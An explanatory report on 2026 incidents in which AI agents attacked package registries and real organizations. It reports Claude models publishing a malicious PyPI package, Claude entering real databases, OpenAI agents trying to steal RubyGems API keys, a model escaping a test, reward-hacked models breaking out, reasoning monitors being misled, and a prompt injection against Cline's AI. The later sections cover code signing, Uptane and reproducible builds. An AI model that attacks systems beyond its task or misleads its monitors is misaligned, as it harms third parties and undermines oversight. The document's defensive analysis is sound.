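As of December 2026, no AI is publicly known to have taken over a device maker's update channel. But during that year, AI agents uploaded harmful software to two public package registries, and an outsider used a software company's own AI to get into its official updates. These cases are early evidence on whether an autonomous AI could gain power over a channel and whether it might try to, both of which are disputed.

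A package registry is a public collection of software components that developers' computers download. PyPI serves the Python programming language, and RubyGems serves Ruby. Few developers write every part of a program themselves, so a single registry may supply components to many products.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computers. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find secret text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran some of these exercises in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular.

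On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped, according to Dubach (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began checking past exercises for any in which Claude had reached the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations. In all three, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and neither company had noticed.

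In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve an exercise by publishing a harmful package on PyPI that it expected the fictional target to install. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point tried and failed to get money for a phone number.

The package eventually ran on 15 real systems. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package reached no ordinary developers. It still did harm, because one company's scanner exposed login credentials and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.

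PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package within an hour, before Anthropic knew it existed. Removal prevented further installations but could not take back the credentials. Claude was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

### How Claude judged whether the internet was real

Early in the run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it might have reached the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When security scanners began to install the package, Claude took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

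Anthropic later revised its interpretation of the incidents. In July, it said that Claude had believed the registry was simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model's aims and conduct match what people want. In a follow-up that Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its main evidence was what Claude had written.

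For the September assessment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that Claude had received from other computers during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, Claude had clearly said so about 1 percent of the time. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

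The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Claude was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, Claude wrote that its target might be real. But it went beyond the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without these signs. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet was the only addition that always stopped Claude from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 percent of replays.

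Claude stopped in 90 percent of replays when it was reminded, just before its next action, which systems the exercise covered. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 percent. A device maker that has an AI help prepare updates therefore has to enforce its rules through the surrounding systems, because the AI may stop following a rule in its instructions during a long task.

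These percentages are approximate because replays do not reproduce the original setting exactly and other AI models graded many of the answers. Anthropic also has an interest in how the public sees its models, although here it revised its account to its own disadvantage. By September it had signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, to investigate the incidents.

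### Other intrusions that went unnoticed

In the second of the July incidents, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs, it recognized that the company was real but continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

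In the third, an unreleased research model entered one company's systems and stopped after identifying them as real. In July, Anthropic saw this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed the run for its September assessment, the model kept attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The follow-up added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July review had missed it because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

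Seven runs out of 481 million is not a useful or reassuring rate, because Claude probably didn't have the same opportunity in all of them. Most of the runs probably had no open connection and no instruction to attack anything.

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Members of Congress complained, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. A device maker therefore cannot count on an AI's developer to warn it in time.

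### The RubyGems uploads

In May 2026, RubyGems received a large number of new packages whose purpose puzzled security companies. The packages collected already public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils. RubyGems suspended new registrations on May 12, removed more than 500 packages the next day and reopened registration on May 16.

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the uploads to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. They counted more than 2,000 packages submitted on May 11 and 12, and another 88 later in May and in June. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection program classified the samples they tested as entirely AI-written.

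The names alone are weak evidence because anyone can put a company's initials on a file. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the report on his blog, was more convinced by the resemblance to an earlier incident, in which agents edited disused public wikis while looking up similar files in similar ways. OpenAI had already acknowledged that those agents were its own.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had also been involved at RubyGems and said their tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages.

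OpenAI's reply is consistent with the report. Collecting public records is harmless, and nothing suggests that anyone told the agents to attack a registry. But the agents also ran their own code on a service that produces documentation for Ruby packages and tried to steal other users' API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a program act for a user and, in some cases, publish new versions of that user's packages.

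A stolen key could have done more harm than 2,000 new packages, because developers' computers routinely download new versions of packages they already use, while hardly anyone had a reason to install the new ones. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the attempt succeeded. OffSeq's notice at the time, *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, reported no compromise of existing packages. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, more than two months after the attempt.

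The researchers worked mainly from the public packages and could not see the agents' reasoning, so they cannot say why the agents chose this approach. They report that OpenAI had not disclosed its role to RubyGems before September. Willison points out that OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and did not contact RubyGems.

In July OpenAI described another case, in which one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

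### How an outsider misled Cline's AI

Cline is an AI coding assistant. Its developers had set up an AI to sort problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. According to Krebs on Security (2026), which relied on an analysis by the security firm Grith, an attacker submitted a report on January 28, 2026 that looked ordinary but contained an instruction for the AI.

Security specialists call this prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to examine as the same kind of text, so it can mistake one for the other. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a harmful package into one of Cline's official updates. Thousands of computers that received the update installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, with full system access and without their owners' consent. OpenClaw is a publicly available assistant, but an attacker with the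 same access could presumably have installed something worse.

Of the cases from 2026, this one comes closest to a compromised update channel. As in the SolarWinds attack, the harmful software arrived as an official update from a supplier that users trusted. But a person chose the goal and used the AI only to gain access. Grith compares the AI to a "confused deputy", someone an outsider tricks into misusing their authority.

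A maker of cars or inverters would run a similar risk if it let an AI that reads customers' fault reports also start a build or approve a file. It can reduce the risk by keeping authority over releases away from any AI that reads messages from strangers.

### Tests of AI's ability to attack computers

On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain the incident. The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were again switched off.

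Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that, like the one in the PyPI incident, gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. The model could complete it only by going beyond the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

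These figures are better evidence of willingness than of skill. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. These methods were enough to enter poorly protected systems, but their success is weak evidence that Claude could reach a well-guarded signing key. However, AI models' skills are improving quickly, and by December unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

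### Attackers who use AI

People have already used AI to break into physical devices. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate network security appliances in at least 55 countries. Krebs on Security reports that this took five weeks and that the attacker gave up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones. The attacker got in through weak logins rather than the manufacturer's update channel, which could have reached many more appliances at once.

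According to Amazon, the attacker used well-known techniques and gained efficiency and scale from AI, not deeper technical skill. The attacker relied mainly on one AI service to plan and to develop tools, and used a second to help move further into particular networks. Krebs on Security notes that automating attacks around the world would normally take a highly skilled team.

A person directed the AI in this attack. The attacker needed little skill, which may be what matters most to device makers. Small criminal groups may now find it worthwhile to attack companies whose systems were once too much trouble.

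### Why a registry is easier to enter than a maker's channel

PyPI and RubyGems are designed to let anyone register and publish packages, and they look for harmful ones afterwards. A carmaker's update channel should accept software only from the maker's own staff and systems, and the car checks for a signature that outsiders cannot produce. Claude had difficulty opening a PyPI account during a run of almost 1,900 actions, which suggests that even modest checks on newcomers can slow an AI considerably.

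A new package also reaches few computers at first, because most download only packages that someone has chosen. Claude's package ran on 15 systems, apparently all scanners. A manufacturer's signed update, by contrast, can go to every device of the right model. Publishing in a registry is therefore easier for an AI than gaining control of a manufacturer's update channel, but it gives the AI much less power.

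A public registry can still be a route into a maker's update channel. Makers use components from these registries in their software, so a harmful package could end up in an update that carries the maker's signature. An intruder would have a better chance of this by taking over an established package than by publishing a new one. The RubyGems agents' attempt to steal API keys is worrying because stolen keys could allow such a takeover, though there is no evidence that the agents wanted to reach any particular product.

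PyPI could delete Claude's package because PyPI's owners still controlled the repository. A maker that had lost control of its update channel might have to regain it before withdrawing a harmful update.

### Assigned tasks and missing safeguards

No AI in these cases is known to have chosen its own final goal. Claude was trying to complete an exercise, and OpenAI's agents were apparently looking up public information. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight. This is evidence against the idea that these models wanted power for themselves. It is weaker evidence that an AI would leave an update channel alone, because controlling one could also help it complete an ordinary task.

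The Claude incidents are also a poor guide to how released models behave, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had left out its usual safeguards, which it says would have blocked the behaviour. The RubyGems case is harder to dismiss on these grounds because, if OpenAI is right that the tasks were benign, its agents tried to steal keys without being told to attack anything.

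Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents. One that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Another kind, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. People can run open models on their own computers without either kind of monitor.

Flawed training may explain part of the behaviour. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which it could score well by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a high score. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. The experiment suggests that training mistakes can make an AI willing to attack systems that stand between it and a good result, even if nobody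 intended to build a power-seeking AI.

Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, expects more incidents of this kind. Gan told the Associated Press that safety increasingly depends on what authority an AI has and which of its actions need approval (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Device makers can decide both for the AI systems they use, but with someone else's AI they have to rely on protecting their keys, accounts and build systems.

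## What code signing proves and how signing power can be divided

Device makers cannot control how other people's AIs behave, but they can limit what their own devices accept, usually through code signing. If a device checks signatures properly, even a very capable AI cannot produce an update that the device will install unless the AI can use or work out the right private key. The strength of this protection depends on what a signature proves and on how many people and systems can produce one.

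### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on a thermostat update shows that someone able to use the maker's private key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. This holds only if nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same digest.

A valid signature does not show that a file is safe. SolarWinds unknowingly signed an intruder's code, and buggy code can be signed just as validly as the corrected version. The signer may have checked only that the request came from someone authorized to make it, without ever reading the file.

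A signature also does not show that the key's holder acted freely. If Apple had obeyed the court order the FBI obtained in 2016, the iPhone could not have distinguished the resulting signature from one Apple gave willingly. The same is true of a signature from an employee under threat, an intruder using the key without permission, or an AI that is allowed to request signatures but has misunderstood its task.

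A signature on a file also does not show that the file is the newest one, that it works with the device's other software, or that the maker wants this particular device to have it. The maker can sign a separate statement for each of these facts, and different people or machines can hold the keys for different statements.

### Four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework is a general design for distributing software that works this way. It is designed to limit what any one key can do, on the assumption that an intruder will eventually obtain one. Four roles each sign a different kind of metadata (short files describing the updates).

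The root role signs a list that specifies, for each role including itself, which public keys devices should trust and how many of those keys must sign. If somebody steals another role's key, the root role can replace it. Whoever controls the root role can replace every key, so the root role's own keys need the strongest protection.

The targets role signs the list of approved files and their digests, which makes it the closest of the four to ordinary code signing. It can also delegate, for example by letting a supplier approve files for its own parts.

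The snapshot role signs a record of which versions of these lists belong together. Without this record, an intruder who controlled the server could pair one supplier's current list with another's old one, and the device might install a combination that nobody had tested.

The timestamp role signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. The statement expires quickly, so somebody has to keep renewing it. Suppose the thermostat company releases version 12 to fix a flaw in version 11, and an intruder hides the release by having the server repeat last week's statement. Once that statement expires, the thermostat can detect that something is wrong, although it can't distinguish an intruder from a broken server.

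Uptane, which adapts this design for cars, suggests that root metadata might last a year and that the director's other metadata, described below, should expire in about a day. A car whose clock runs far ahead will reject good metadata as expired, and one whose clock runs behind may accept expired metadata, so Uptane requires a secure source of time.

### Online and offline keys

A server can use an online key automatically, but it cannot reach an offline key. According to Uptane, a maker can keep an offline key in a specialized security device or on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, as long as the update server has no access to it.

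Online keys are convenient for frequent tasks such as renewing a timestamp every day, because nobody has to fetch a key from offline storage. But an intruder who takes over a server can use every online key on it. Uptane therefore recommends offline keys for the root role, which signs rarely and whose keys could do the most damage if misused. It accepts online keys for roles that sign often and carry less risk.

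### The image repository and the director repository

Two cars of the same model may contain different parts and need different software, so a carmaker has to choose a set of files for each car. With millions of cars, only an automated system can do that, and it needs keys that are kept online. If those same keys could approve new software, an intruder on the server could approve whatever they wanted.

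Uptane separates the two decisions. The image repository holds the software that the maker has approved for any of its cars. People sign its list of files with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or once a month, and every car receives the same list. The director repository is a server that selects what each car should install and signs a fresh list for that car with an online key.

A computer in the car that checks both lists installs a file only if the lists agree. An intruder who takes over the director repository therefore cannot make that computer accept software the intruder wrote. The intruder could still withhold updates or pick a combination of genuine files that do not work together. That could be serious in a car, but it gives the intruder much less power than being able to write the brake software.

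The carmaker can also let each supplier sign the software for its own parts. Someone who steals one supplier's key then gains power over only that supplier's parts. But more companies hold keys, and the carmaker has to trust each one to protect its own. If the carmaker doubts a supplier, it can sign on that supplier's behalf.

| Role | What it signs | Usual keys | Failure it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
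| Root | Which keys to trust | Offline, several required | Theft of another role's key, because root can replace it |
| Targets, image repository | Files approved for any car | Offline, several required | Takeover of a server, because the server cannot approve new files |
| A supplier's delegated role | Files for that supplier's parts | Held by the supplier, preferably offline | Theft of one supplier's key, which affects only its parts |
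| Targets, director repository | Files for one particular car | Online | Delivery of genuine files to the wrong car |
| Snapshot | Which lists belong together | Usually online | Mixing of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | Usually online | Concealment of new updates for longer than the expiry time |

### Full and partial verification

Uptane calls the complete set of checks full verification. The computer that downloads updates for the whole car must perform it. Some of the car's other computers are too slow or have too little memory for this, so Uptane lets them perform partial verification, checking only the director's list for that car. This may mean checking a single signature.

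Partial verification loses much of the protection that the two repositories provide. A computer that doesn't check the image repository's list cannot detect that the director has named an unapproved file. The downloading computer still checks both lists on its behalf, but if an intruder gets past that computer or onto the car's internal wiring, the only remaining protection is a single online key.

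These computers also have no secure way to retire a key, because they do not process root metadata, which the other computers use to detect that the maker has replaced a key. The maker can send new software with a new list of trusted keys, but the computer checks that software with the old key, so a thief who has the old key can also send software that passes the check. After a serious key theft, Uptane recommends bringing the cars to a dealer.

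Full verification is therefore better wherever the hardware allows it. Carmakers buy a great many chips, which gives them a reason to choose slower, cheaper ones, but a computer with a cheap chip may still control a moving part. Uptane also warns that manufacturers may be tempted to save money by neglecting to replace keys, although key replacement is among the design's most important protections.

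### How much a signing threshold helps

A signing threshold requires several separate keys to sign before a device accepts a file. Suppose a maker has one signing key, and there is a 10 percent chance that a thief obtains it at some point during the product's life. The chance that the thief can sign updates is then also 10 percent. (The figure is only for illustration, as nobody has measured the real one.)

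Now suppose the maker has five keys and any three must sign. Each key still has a 10 percent chance of theft, and the thefts are independent, meaning that losing one key makes it no more likely that the maker loses another. The thief needs at least three keys, which can happen in three ways:

- exactly three keys stolen: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four keys stolen: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
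- all five keys stolen: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The 10 in the top line is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five, and the 5 in the next line is the number of ways to choose four. The total is 0.00856, or about 0.86 percent, so the threshold reduces the risk to less than a tenth of what it was.

Keys can be destroyed or forgotten as well as stolen, and if fewer remain than the threshold requires, the maker can no longer sign its own updates. The next table gives both risks for several thresholds. The third column is based on a separate assumption that each key has a 10 percent chance of becoming unusable.

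| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the maker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.04% | 0.50% |

Uptane gives a threshold of 5 of 8 keys as an example for the root role and 3 of 4 for the image repository's targets role. For a supplier's role it calls for at least 1 of 2, so that the supplier has a spare if it loses a key. A spare key makes theft more likely, since a thief can use either one. That may be acceptable for a supplier of seat heaters, but Uptane recommends higher thresholds for roles that can affect more of a car's computers.

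Thresholds also slow signing. If an update needs three signers, three people have to be available when the maker urgently needs to repair a flaw.

### When five keys amount to one

The calculation depends on the keys being independent. If all five are on one server, a thief who breaks into it gets them all. If the chance of a break-in is 10 percent, the risk is 10 percent again, and the extra keys add no security. For this reason, Uptane allows the director's online roles to use a single key each.

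Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. Let *c* be the chance that an intruder takes over some system that can use all five keys, and suppose the keys are otherwise independent. The risk is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.00856.

If *c* is 1 percent, the total risk is about 1.8 percent, more than twice the risk with fully independent keys. If *c* is 10 percent, the total is about 10.8 percent, slightly higher than the risk with one key.

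A shared system can defeat the threshold even if it doesn't store the keys. One example is an account system whose administrator can reset the passwords of all five key holders. Another is a build system, if all five people sign whatever it gives them. Five careful employees at SolarWinds would probably have signed the altered Orion update, since the source code was clean.

AI could create a similar dependence. If all five key holders use the same AI model to check an update before signing, a flaw that one copy misses, or a message that deceives it, is likely to get past the others. The maker could reduce this problem by having at least some signers examine the file in different ways.

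### What a formal analysis of Uptane found

Dividing keys among roles makes the rules more complicated, which can leave gaps. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps by translating Uptane's written standard into a mathematical model and using software to search it for sequences of events that broke a security requirement.

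They combined a cryptographic protocol verifier, which worked out which messages an attacker could forge or repeat, with a model checker, which used those results to explore how the whole system could behave. They tested eight requirements under nine assumptions about the attacker. The requirements included that a car's computer never accepts software written by an attacker and never returns to an older version. The assumptions ranged from no attacker to one who held even root keys, with another case for an intrusion at a supplier. The work concentrated on computers that perform partial verification.

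The analysis found six new weaknesses and all five known ones. Some could prevent cars from installing new updates, and others could cause cars to install the wrong ones. The software proved that no attack was possible within the model for 14 combinations of requirement and attacker. In a few other cases, it ran out of time.

Uptane's standards body accepted the findings. Version 2.1 of the standard addressed two of the new weaknesses, and work on others was still under way when the paper appeared.

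Lorch and colleagues report that none of the attacks exploiting Uptane's eleven weaknesses required the image repository's offline keys, so the weaknesses lay mostly where Uptane had already accepted less protection. This is encouraging, but it is a concern too, because the attacks need only what an intruder is most likely to get. The analysis also showed that leaving out some optional safeguards in combination lets a weaker attacker succeed, so a carmaker that drops two of them to save effort may lose more protection than it expects.

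The researchers examined the standard, not the software in any car. They knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test. The implementation in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by several large carmakers, omitted core parts of the standard, including some metadata checks. A carmaker's statement that it uses Uptane is therefore weak evidence that its cars have all the protections described here.

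### How all the keys can fail together

Lorch and colleagues also assumed, as such analyses usually do, that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. This holds only as long as nobody can derive the private key from the public key, which is stored in every device.

If somebody finds a fast way to do this, keeping a key in a safe deposit box doesn't protect it, because the thief never needs to open the box. A threshold doesn't help either if all the keys use the same algorithm, since the same method can recover each of them. A weak algorithm is another shared cause of failure, like the server that holds all five keys, but it can affect many makers at once.

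RSA, one of the most common signature schemes, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The task gets harder as the number gets longer, so engineers describe an RSA key by its length in bits. A key that was long enough when a maker built it into a tractor may become too short before the tractor wears out, because computers and factoring methods improve.

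### The warnings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in internet cryptography that lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. Researchers at the two companies found them separately. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for the most sensitive US government systems, had urged the owners and suppliers of those systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines this as a family of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the US standards for it use different mathematics and do not share the new weaknesses.

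Neither the companies nor the NSA named the affected algorithms, so outside experts have tried to infer them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) pointed to a list of algorithms that the agency wants organizations to look for in their systems. The list covers the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, and Valsorda concluded that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic curves suit small devices because they provide short keys and fast signatures.

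Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's older guidance already called for a larger curve or for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without any new discovery.

Browser makers' plans support Valsorda's view. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Chrome and Mozilla have announced moves away from P-256, the most familiar 256-bit curve. Chrome plans to stop trusting it for certificates used to validate other certificates, while still trusting 2,048-bit RSA there, even though experts had previously considered P-256 stronger. Browser makers need a reason to disrupt websites, so this is better evidence than the wording of a list, though still indirect.

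Petersson (2026) reports in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that the security expert Bruce Schneier read the advisory as a break of elliptic-curve systems, but "almost certainly not a break that exposes operational systems". Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but he did not know the details.

The most important unknown for device makers is how much an attack would cost. Chrome will keep accepting P-256 for individual websites, which suggests that breaking one key is not yet cheap. But a key that can approve updates for a million cars is worth much more to an attacker than the key to one website, so an attack too expensive to use against ordinary websites might still be worthwhile against a large fleet. A firmware key is more like the certificates that Chrome will stop trusting, because its holder can vouch for many other things.

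It is also unknown whether anyone else has found the weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months, which makes it more plausible that others will. An autonomous AI might one day use such a weakness to obtain signing power without entering the maker's network or deceiving its staff. Even with a known weakness, however, recovering a particular key may take a great deal of computing power.

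### Moving firmware to post-quantum signatures

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They can do this quickly because most of their systems are computers they control and can reconfigure, whereas a maker of meters or tractors has equipment in other people's homes and fields.

The NSA's announcement emphasizes firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which are the fixed keys and code that a device relies on to begin its checks. The agency advises organizations to deal with these early, because changing them after purchase "may be difficult or impossible", and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, told the same site that nobody had broken RSA and that much of the guidance was old, but said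 this point was the one to notice. Organizations will have to replace such equipment, and most have not budgeted for it.

The NSA's advice is aimed at national security systems and their suppliers, who face a January 1 deadline under the agency's list of approved algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Most makers of cars and thermostats have no such deadline.

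The shortest signatures in ML-DSA, the main new signature standard, are about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for the older P-256. The difference hardly matters on a phone, but a car computer that can barely check one signature today may not be able to check the new kind. Firmware can also use hash-based signatures, which depend only on the security of a hash function. NIST approved two such schemes in 2020. In both, the signer must keep careful records to avoid using the same one-time key twice, which makes it harder to keep backup copies of a signing key in several places.

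A maker gains little from adding a post-quantum key until its devices either stop trusting the old key or require both signatures. A device that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker scheme, but if it requires both, an attacker has to break both. Valsorda observes that authentication becomes secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Car computers that perform partial verification have no secure way to drop a key over the air, so they may be among the last parts of a car to benefit.

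New signature schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the result was easy to check because anyone could run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovered keys and signed chosen messages. HAWK was only a candidate and no working product was affected, but a maker that had adopted it early would have had to switch schemes again.

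Makers therefore need devices that can change signature algorithms and have enough spare memory and processing power to do so. But anyone who can change a device's signature algorithm can also switch it to a weak one. Changing the algorithm should be protected at least as well as Uptane's root role, with offline keys and approval required from several independent people.

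## Checking that released software matches its source

A signature shows who approved a finished file, but not whether the file was built from the developers' source code. The SolarWinds intruder exploited this gap by adding code during the build. Open-source software has the same problem. Lamb (2026), a free-software developer, points out that anyone may inspect its source code, but almost all software reaches users already compiled. An intruder can therefore add malicious code during compilation or distribution, where people reading the source will not find it.

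### How independent builds expose a change

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. *Free software activities in October 2025* (Lamb, 2025) explains that several parties can then build the software separately, compare digests and agree on whether someone tampered with one of the builds. Most software needs some work before this is possible. A build system may write the current time into the file or combine components in whatever order the disk lists them, and either difference changes the digest. Developers have to remove such variations and make sure every builder uses the same versions of the same tools.

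Suppose the thermostat company publishes the source code of version 12, and the company, a university and a consumer group each build it and sign the resulting digest. Suppose also that an intruder has secretly altered the company's build system.

| Builder | Build system | Start of digest |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat company | Altered | 9c41 |
| University | Sound | 3f7a |
| Consumer group | Sound | 3f7a |

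The mismatch shows that something is wrong. The two matching digests are a reason to suspect the company, but it would also get a different digest if it had innocently used a newer compiler. Somebody has to compare the files to find the cause.

The thermostats can act on the digests without waiting for that investigation. If they accept a file only when at least two of the three builders agree on it, they will reject the altered file and can still install the clean one. Requiring all three to agree is safer against an intruder who controls two builders, but it lets the intruder in this example block every update by keeping the company's digest different.

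Neither rule helps if the harmful code is in the source itself or if all three builders download the same compromised compiler, because all three will produce the same harmful software. An autonomous AI that took over a developer's account could add a subtle flaw to the source, and rebuilding would not reveal it.

### Which software outsiders can rebuild

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, now requires packages to be reproducible. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian will no longer accept into its next release new packages that nobody can reproduce or existing packages that stop being reproducible. Debian still allows exceptions but hopes to need fewer over time.

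*Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that about 98 percent of Debian packages that work on any type of processor can be reproduced from their source, with 414 failures among nearly 24,000. A public service tries to rebuild Debian's official packages and reports the results, so users don't have to take the project's word that the packages match their source.

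Other projects are less advanced. PyPI, where Claude Mythos 5 published its harmful package, has no defined way to reproduce a build, according to *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026). Cannon thinks such a method could work without extra effort from the people who upload packages.

### What a build record adds

A build record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. Checking the record takes less work than rebuilding the software, but the person checking has to trust the system that wrote it. The in-toto project provides a common format for these statements, which can cover each step from source code to finished package. SLSA, a related set of rules, grades build systems by how hard it is to falsify their records. At its Level 3, a build system must prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing the key that signs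 the records.

In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of tools for web developers, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. The malicious packages carried valid build records because the attackers had published them through legitimate build systems. The SANS Internet Storm Center concluded that such a record proves only that TanStack's system built the package, not that the package is safe. SLSA (2026) responded to reports of "valid" Level 3 records by saying that the build system had not met the isolation requirements for that level. The project was defending its own rules, but its argument is sound, because a record can't be more trustworthy than the system that signs it.

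Better isolation would probably not have prevented an attack the following month on Red Hat, a software company. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that an attacker used an employee's account to bypass code review and publish at least 32 malicious packages. The build records were accurate, because Red Hat's own system had built the packages from the code it received.

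A missing build record can also be a warning, if anyone checks for it. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript component. Datadog Security Labs reports that they were available for about three hours and that the previous genuine release had come through the project's build system. The malicious versions had no build record, and nothing rejected them for lacking one, according to VentureBeat. One company's scanner flagged them within six minutes, but the first infection had come after 89 seconds.

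### How a public log exposes a secret release

A public release log lists the digest of every file that a maker has released. An insider or intruder could rewrite this list if it were kept in an ordinary database. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes logs that accept only additions and make any change to an old entry easy to detect. The programming language Go uses such a log to record the digests of its software components.

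These logs get this property from a tree of digests. A program computes a digest for each entry, then a digest for each pair of digests, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that a file is in a log of a million entries, the log's operator needs to supply only about 20 digests, because halving a million about 20 times leaves one. Outside parties called witnesses save each root and check that the next version of the log still contains every earlier entry. If they compare roots, they can also catch an operator who gives different people different versions of the log.

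Sigstore, a free signing service, records each signature in a public log, so developers can look for signatures that someone else made in their name. But a logged signature does not show that a file is safe, and the attackers in May 2026 signed their malicious packages through Sigstore.

Google publishes a log for the system software of its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 6. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) says the log would expose system software signed with a stolen key, because that software would not match any official entry. Google has since extended the idea to its apps on Android phones generally, beginning with versions released after May 1, 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent".

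The log should also make it possible to detect a version made for a single phone, which is what the FBI wanted from Apple in 2016. But the FBI already had that phone, so a log would have made a difference only if the phone itself rejected unlisted software. To check a Pixel, the owner has to connect it to a computer and run a verification program, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

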